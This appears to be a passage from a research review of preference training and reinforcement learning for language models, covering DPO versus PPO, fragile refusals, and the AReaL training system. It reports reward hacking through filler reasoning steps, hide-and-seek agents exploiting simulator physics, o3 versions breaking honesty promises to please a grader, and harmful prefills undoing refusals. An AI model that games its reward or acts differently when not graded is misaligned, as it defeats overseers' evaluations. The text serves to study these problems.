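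To prevent this, the researchers kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores. Refusals no longer dropped, and refusal rates rose more than they did when an ordinary fine-tuning term was added to the loss. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusals fell again when more were kept. Because the method discards most of the data, it may be cheaper to collect pairs whose answers differ more clearly. DPO caused no displacement on a separate set of human-labeled pairs of this kind.

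### DPO against PPO

Wu's group had already found a related weakness in DPO. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), with Wu as last author, proves that every policy PPO can reach by optimizing a learned reward also minimizes the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot reach every policy that minimizes that loss.

Their example has three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and the third 0, and the data contains one comparison, in which the first answer beats the second. Any policy that gives the second answer probability 0 minimizes the DPO loss. This includes a policy that gives the first answer 0.1 and the third 0.9, although nobody has judged the third answer. PPO's penalty rules this policy out because the reference model never gives the third answer.

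The theorem shows that bad solutions exist but does not show that training finds them. Real language models also give every answer a nonzero probability, so in practice the penalty discourages unfamiliar answers without forbidding them. Razin and colleagues provide stronger evidence on this point, because DPO moved probability to bad answers in their experiments.

Xu and colleagues compared the methods on dialogue, safety and programming. They also tested iterative DPO, which repeatedly generates new answers with the latest model and labels them for another round of training.

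| Test | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, Llama 2 7B | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Helpfulness score, Llama 2 7B | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| Introductory programming problems, Code Llama 34B | 38.6% | not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContests, Code Llama 34B | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

On a general dialogue dataset, GPT-4 rated PPO's answer better than DPO's in 42% of comparisons and worse in 30%, with the rest tied. Starting from the same model as PPO, DPO reached a safety rate of only 55.4%. Further fine-tuning on safe answers raised this to 71.8%, and then removing pairs in which both answers were safe or both were unsafe raised it to 95.8%. This fits the later finding about similar pairs. However, removing the pairs of safe answers made the model much less helpful.

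DPO scored zero on CodeContests, a set of competition problems, because its training broke down completely and the model wrote meaningless fragments of code. That score is weak evidence about how well DPO can work on programming when training stays stable. The programming tests also suited PPO, because running the code gave it an almost perfect reward without a reward model that could be wrong. With the smallest Code Llama model, supervised fine-tuning did slightly better than PPO on programming problems of all three difficulty levels.

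PPO needed careful settings too. With a small batch size of 64 and none of the changes below, it solved only 18.0% of the introductory problems, far fewer than before training. Three changes helped:

- Normalizing the advantages, meaning that each batch's estimates of how much better an output did than expected are put on a common scale, raised the result to 38.1%.
- Much larger batches raised it to 42.3%.
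- Letting the reference model slowly follow the model in training, so that the penalty did not tie it to its starting point, raised it to 44.4%.

Later comparisons found a smaller gap. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the same 13-billion-parameter model on five datasets with each method. PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average. It was 2.9 points better on coding and 2.3 better on safety, but 2.5 worse on truthfulness. The choice of preference dataset mattered much more, with average DPO scores ranging from 51.5 to 61.0.

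DPO normally learns from a fixed set of answers, whereas PPO learns from new ones that the model writes during training. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a Meta study that did not involve Danqi Chen, tested how much of PPO's advantage comes from this difference. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's win rate on AlpacaEval was 53.2% after DPO on fixed answers, 83.1% after DPO on new answers, and 75.2% after GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares each answer with others to the same prompt. DPO still reached 81.6% when the model writing the answers was updated only once every ten steps. On math problems, the methods that used new answers performed about equally well, and all beat DPO on fixed answers.

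In *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, DPO on fixed answers improved the model, while DPO on new answers hardly changed it. The researchers attribute this to the model learning to exploit the biases of a separate reward model. But Lanchantin and colleagues also used a separate reward model on their chat tasks, so a reward model's accuracy on the task probably matters more than whether it is separate.

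No method is always best in theory, either. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) proved that a reward model followed by reinforcement learning, ordinary DPO, or DPO on newly generated answers can each perform best, depending on how well the reward model and the policy can represent the ground truth. They also constructed a case where only a few features determine the true reward and the reward model needs far fewer comparisons than DPO.

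### Fine-tuning without losing refusals

Models are usually changed again after preference training. A company may fine-tune a finished chat model for its own purpose, and even harmless data can weaken the model's refusals. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that how well refusals survive fine-tuning depends heavily on the safety prompt, an instruction to be helpful and safe that developers put before the user's message. Lyu was one of three joint first authors.

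They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on GSM8K, then gave it 400 harmful requests of kinds that fine-tuned models often fail to refuse. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5, and only answers rated 5 counted as harmful.

| Safety prompt during fine-tuning | Safety prompt in use | Harmful answers | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | No | 2.75% | 20.32% |
| No fine-tuning | Yes | 0.00% | 6.52% |
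| No | No | 11.00% | 33.39% |
| Yes | Yes | 18.08% | 33.51% |
| Yes | No | 6.83% | 31.59% |
| No | Yes | 1.08% | 30.00% |

Developers normally keep the prompt the same in training and use, because a mismatch can hurt performance. In this experiment, keeping the safety prompt throughout gave the worst safety result. Lyu and colleagues recommend fine-tuning without it and restoring it afterwards, which they call "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing". In the same experiment, this approach kept most of the gain in math.

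The method also worked on Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 27.0% of the requests when the safety prompt was present during both training and use. Adding the prompt only during use lowered this to 4.5%, still above the original 0.75%, with almost no loss in math accuracy. Stopping training early gave a worse balance of safety and accuracy.

Adding examples of refusals to the fine-tuning data also helped, but mainly against requests that were similar to the examples. On harmful requests in a very different style, a model trained with these examples and the safety prompt throughout still gave harmful answers 12% of the time, compared with 4% when the safety prompt was left out of training.

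The researchers say they do not fully understand why the method works. One plausible reason is that a model ties what it learns in fine-tuning partly to the format of the training data, so using a different format afterward brings back more of its earlier behavior. The measured rate of harmful answers also depends heavily on the test. The model that gave harmful answers to 18.08% of these requests did so for only 0.32% of the requests in AdvBench, an older and more widely used set.

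### How deep safety training goes

One reason refusals are fragile may be that safety training changes only a small part of each answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), on which Lyu was third of eight authors, compared Llama 2 and Gemma chat models with the versions from before safety training. The two versions' next-token probabilities differed greatly over the first few tokens of harmful answers and much less after that.

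Those first tokens strongly affect whether a model refuses. The Llama 2 base model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests. When the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. Safety training can therefore look successful even if it teaches a model little more than how to begin a refusal. Ordinary training does little to teach more than this, because people do not write example answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so it gets little practice at recovering from one.

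To supply the missing examples, they first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 artificial answers that start harmfully and then change to a refusal, mixed with ordinary instructions to preserve its other abilities. In tests where an answer had already started harmfully, the share that ended up harmful fell from 42–57% to below 5%. The model's AlpacaEval win rate dropped only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The model also lost less of its safety in later fine-tuning on harmless data, though deliberately harmful data could still undo much of the training.

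The other remedy changes the fine-tuning loss to protect the first five tokens. The loss for each token is −(2/β_t) log σ(β_t log(π/π_aligned)), where π_aligned is the original chat model's probability for that token. As in DPO, the original model serves as a baseline. As fine-tuning raises a token's probability above the baseline, the token's weight in further training falls, and it falls faster when β_t is larger. If the probability has doubled, the weight drops from 1 to 0.4 for the second to fifth tokens, where β_t is 2, but only to about 0.97 for later tokens, where β_t is 0.1.

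The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which gave harmful answers to 1.5% of the test requests before fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning task | Harmful answers, ordinary | Harmful answers, constrained | Task score, ordinary | Task score, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Grade-school math | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

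The constraint worked well on the first two tasks. In math, it lowered accuracy by 4.3 points and improved safety only slightly. The results for Gemma add little evidence, because ordinary fine-tuning on these tasks raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.8% to at most 2.9%.

The later paper *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) complicates the picture of shallow safety. It examined models' internal states by inserting, partway through an answer, the markers that normally open the assistant's turn. At these markers, the internal states clearly distinguished harmful text from harmless text, and the difference grew further into the answer. The distinction was much less clear at ordinary tokens. A model may therefore detect harm well beyond the point where safety training has much effect on what it writes.

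How far into an answer safety training has an effect also depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) divided DPO training into stages and measured how strongly the staged training suppressed each token of unsafe answers. Across three models, total suppression was about three times that of standard DPO. It also lasted past the opening, averaging 9.0 between tokens 20 and 100, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO.

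## Reinforcement learning: exploited rewards, human partners and large-scale training

### Hide-and-seek

Before he turned to language models, Yi Wu worked on agents in simulated games. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. Wu, one of seven authors, helped design variants of the game, built some of the tests of what the agents had learned, and ran the comparisons with agents rewarded for exploring.

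Each game has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, at least three movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. It lasts 240 time steps. The seekers cannot move during the first 96, so the hiders have time to prepare. Agents can move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. After the preparation phase, the hiders get −1 at each step if the seekers can see any of them and +1 otherwise. The seekers get the opposite. An agent that strays too far outside the play area gets −10, and no agent is rewarded directly for using boxes or ramps.

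The agents learned by playing against copies of themselves (self-play), so they always faced opponents of about their own strength. New strategies appeared in a regular order.

| Games played | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them |
| About 100 million | Seekers climb into the shelters using ramps |
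| About 110 million | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them |
| About 380 million | Seekers ride on boxes to the shelters |
| Later | Hiders lock every box before building |

The researchers had expected the locked ramps to be the last stage. But a seeker could climb a locked ramp, step onto a box, grab it and "surf" to the shelter, because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were not touching the ground. Some hiders left the play area behind a shield of boxes, and other agents exploited small errors in the simulated physics.

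With the standard settings, the agents needed 132 million games, played over 34 hours of training, to learn to lock the ramps. With much smaller batches of data, training never converged.

The designers wanted agents that used objects sensibly, but the reward depended only on who could see whom. The same training produced both the shelters, which the designers welcomed, and the surfing, which they regarded as a flaw to remove in future environments, because the reward did not distinguish between them. The experiment provides little evidence about deception or disobedience, since the agents had no information about what the designers intended. The surfing also came from a mistake in the simulator, and a different reward might not have prevented it. The agents also did not become generally skilled. Those trained on hide-and-seek did better than both comparison groups on three of five new tasks,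 and the differences were modest.

### Partners with preferences of their own

Self-play works less well for cooperation with people, who may not care about the official score. Yu, Gao and colleagues studied this problem in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), using Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and serve soup. Wu was one of two corresponding authors.

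Earlier methods trained an agent with a varied pool of partners, but every partner tried to maximize the game's score. In one kitchen, where the tomatoes are far away, the partners all learned to make onion soup. A person who dislikes onions might make tomato soup anyway. The trained agent then ruined the tomato soup by adding onions.

Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP) gives some training partners goals of their own. The researchers list events in the game, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and draw a random weight for each. A partner's hidden reward is the weighted sum of these events. For example, if placing a tomato is worth 1 and placing an onion −1, a partner that places five tomatoes and two onions gets 3. Each partner learns to maximize its hidden reward while a teammate maximizes the game's score. The researchers then remove partners that behave too much like others and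 add some trained on the ordinary score, for a pool of 36. The final agent plays with random partners from this pool and must infer from each partner's moves how to score with it.

Yu and colleagues prove that for any fixed way of playing, some hidden reward can account for it. This is a limited guarantee, because a hidden reward of zero everywhere satisfies the theorem by making every way of playing equally good for the partner. Experiments are needed to show whether random weights produce partners that resemble real people.

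The table compares HSP with the best of three earlier methods when the partner followed a simple script that was not in the training pool.

| Kitchen | Partner's habit | Best earlier method | HSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant Tomato | Only adds tomatoes | 23.3 | 277.9 |
| Distant Tomato | Adds tomatoes and delivers soup | 180.4 | 234.6 |
| Counter Circuit | Leaves dishes on the counters | 57.2 | 78.5 |
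| Many Orders | Only adds tomatoes | 282.6 | 317.8 |
| Many Orders | Adds tomatoes and delivers soup | 329.1 | 324.5 |

The large gain in the first row comes from a case the researchers chose because earlier methods fail there. With partners that imitated recorded human play, HSP was slightly better than the earlier methods in one kitchen and about equal to the best of them in two others.

They also recruited 60 volunteers aged 18 to 30 and assigned them to five groups, one for each kitchen. The volunteers first played freely and ranked the agents by helpfulness, and they clearly preferred HSP. They then tried to score as many points as possible. In Many Orders, teams with the HSP agent averaged 382.5 points, against at most 323.5 with the others. In Distant Tomato, HSP was the only agent that correctly added tomatoes to a partly filled pot. With people who preferred onions, it scored almost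 as well as the best earlier method (340.3 points against 343.7), so its flexibility barely lowered its score. In the two simplest kitchens, all the methods scored about the same.

Someone has to list the relevant events in advance, which is much easier for a cooking game than for an office or a home. The final agent also still maximizes the game's score, so it helps a person make tomato soup because the soup earns points, and it has no incentive to help with anything the person wants that doesn't raise the score.

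### Exploited rewards in mathematical reasoning

Unlike the exact game score in Overcooked, a learned reward can be wrong, and training may exploit its errors. Gao, Xu and colleagues, with Wu as last author, found a clear case of this when they trained language models on math problems with PPO (*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, 2024).

Their basic reward depended only on whether the final answer was right. To give more detailed feedback, they added scores from a process reward model, which estimates whether each step of a solution is correct. They made its training data by cutting solutions off after each step and having a language model finish each partial solution eight times. A step counted as correct if at least one attempt reached the right answer. An empty step after good work therefore also counted as correct, which probably contributed to what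 happened next.

The model being trained began to write many short steps that did not help solve the problem, some just a single word or an emoji. In one example, the one-word step "nothing" scored 0.13. Because the scores were positive, every extra step raised the total, which reached 146.42.

Gao and colleagues tried two corrections. Clip replaces a step's score r with min(r − η, 0), where η is a chosen threshold, so steps that score at least η get zero and the rest get a negative score. Delta subtracts the next step's score from each step's score, except that the second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last gets zero. If four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, Clip with η = 0.7 turns these into 0, 0, −0.1 and −0.2, and an extra filler step that scores 0.12 would lower the total by 0.58. Delta turns the original scores into 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0, which add up to 0.9. This total always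 equals the first step's score, so adding more steps after it doesn't raise the total.

The table shows the accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion weights on MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 24.90% |
| Correct final answer only | 30.58% |
| Final answer plus raw step scores | 11.16% |
| Final answer plus Clip | 30.30% |
| Final answer plus Delta | 30.68% |
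| Final answer plus Clip and Delta | 31.44% |

The figure for raw step scores was measured after one pass through the data, and performance later got even worse. The corrections prevented this collapse, but the result was less than one percentage point better than with the simple reward alone. With both corrections, step scores also helped five other models with up to 7 billion weights, though one of them did no better in its single most likely answers. Penalizing length would not have been enough, because in tests on artificial solutions, repetitive ones could still get a higher total than correct ones despite the penalty.

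### Models that aim at the grader

A model can pad its solutions because padding happened to be rewarded during training, without representing the reward process. A model that has learned what its grader (the program that scores its outputs) tends to reward poses a different problem, because it could change its behavior as soon as it believes the grader rewards something else. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at the AI safety organization Apollo Research and at OpenAI, tested for this second problem in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

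They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other's, the preferences are reversed. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. A model that follows its developers should keep the promise more often when it believes they value honesty, and a model that follows the grader should keep it more often when it believes the grader does.

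The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run without safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they said the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%. In separate experiments on coding style, the open model gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader's preference by 33 percentage points, and a version that others had trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86 points.

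Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models trained to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and on short programming tasks it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. The o3 results come from coding tasks and unreleased versions, so they do not give a rate for the released model. The researchers also cite some evidence from a newer model. Anthropic found that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

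Clip and Delta would not solve this problem because they correct a flawed score. Even if the score were flawless, a model that optimizes for the grader could get full marks and still behave badly when it predicts that it is not being graded.

### AReaL

Wu's group also builds the software for this kind of training. In each round, a language model writes answers to many prompts, and a training program uses their scores to update the weights. Most earlier systems were synchronous, so the update waited until every answer in the batch was finished. Reasoning models write answers of very different lengths. In an example from the conference slides for *AReaL*, one prompt takes two hours and the others ten minutes, so most of the processors would be idle for 110 minutes. Adding processors does not help much, because each one then handles fewer answers at once and spends more time waiting for data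 from memory.

*AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) is a paper from IIIS, Ant Group and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, with Wu as last author. It separates writing answers from updating the model. Three-quarters of the processors write answers continuously, and the rest update the model whenever enough scored answers have arrived. The system then sends the new weights to the writing processors, which stop to load them before continuing their unfinished answers. Different versions of the model may therefore have written different parts of the same answer.

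The drawback is that the training data is partly out of date. AReaL limits this by starting a new answer only if ⌊(N − 1)/B⌋ ≤ i + η, where N is the number of answers started so far, including the new one, B is the number used in each update, i is the number of updates so far, η is the permitted delay, and the brackets mean rounding down. If B = 100, i = 10 and η = 4, the system can start up to 1,500 answers in total. Training has already used 1,000 of them, so at most 500 are waiting or in progress. With η = 0, training is synchronous again.

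AReaL also changes PPO, which normally limits each update by comparing the model with the version that generated the answers. Suppose an old version gave a useful token a probability of 0.1 and the current model gives it 0.3. The ratio is 3, above PPO's usual limit of 1.2, so standard PPO would stop making the token more likely. AReaL instead applies the limit relative to the model just before the update, so the probability can still rise to about 0.36. It also multiplies the token's weight in training by 3 to correct for the old version's lower probability of generating it.

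At η = 4, a 1.5-billion-weight model scored 42.2% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition with this change and 23.3% without it. Synchronous training reached 42.0%. With the change but no limit on delay, the score was 36.9%, so the system needs both the change and the limit.

| Model and task | Synchronous AReaL | verl, a rival synchronous system | AReaL | Speed-up over verl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
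| 1.5 billion weights, math | 41.0 hours | 33.6 hours | 14.8 hours | 2.3 times |
| 7 billion, math | 57.7 hours | 52.1 hours | 25.4 hours | 2.1 times |
| 14 billion, code | 48.8 hours | 44.4 hours | 21.9 hours | 2.0 times |
| 32 billion, code | 51.1 hours | 46.4 hours | 31.1 hours | 1.5 times |

AReaL's headline speed-up of 2.77 times is over its own synchronous version on the smallest model. Its advantage over verl was smaller, and was smallest on the largest model. Accuracy was about the same as with synchronous training. Each result comes from a single run, because repeating such large experiments is expensive.

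### From training runs to running agents

Later work extended AReaL to other hardware and to agents that use tools. *AReaL-Hex* (2025) splits training across different types of processor, since generating answers and updating weights have different hardware needs. Ant Group and Tsinghua released the stable version 1.0 on March 4, 2026, according to GMT8 Press (*Ant Group teams up with Tsinghua University to release the stable version*, 2026). Developers can connect an existing agent to it without rewriting the agent's code. For example, according to the AReaL project page, OpenClaw users only need to change the web address and access key that the agent uses to reach its model.

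In April, AReaL's co-founder Binhang Yuan (2026) presented the plan for the next version in *AReaL 2.0*. It describes training as a small service that developers can attach to agents already at work, so that the agents learn from users' feedback. Version 2.0 was available as open source by early July, as 网易's *Agent的自演进，被刚刚开源的AReaL 2.0按下了加速键* (2026) reported. *AReaL-DTE* (2026), from August, deals with how to send frequent weight updates efficiently in this kind of continuous learning.

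AReaL is a general tool that trains a model on whatever reward the user supplies, and nothing in its design makes the result safer. Its developers do not present it as safety research. Fu and colleagues left out a discussion of wider effects because they considered a training system to have "limited social impact". *AREAL-DTA* (2026), a follow-up on efficiency, also does not single out any consequences for society.

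Open tools like this arguably still help safety research. Studying how reward-seeking develops requires versions of a model saved throughout its training, and for o3 only OpenAI could provide them. With AReaL and an open model, a university group can produce its own, vary the reward and see what changes. The software includes examples of DPO and of training a reward model on Anthropic's public data about helpful and harmless answers, and its license lets anyone use and modify it.

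The same openness makes it cheaper to train more capable agents, including ones with carelessly designed rewards. An agent that keeps learning after release may also stop behaving like the version that passed its safety tests. Lyu's results on fine-tuning and refusals make this a realistic concern. The faster training available to all users improves safety only if some of them use it to study these problems.
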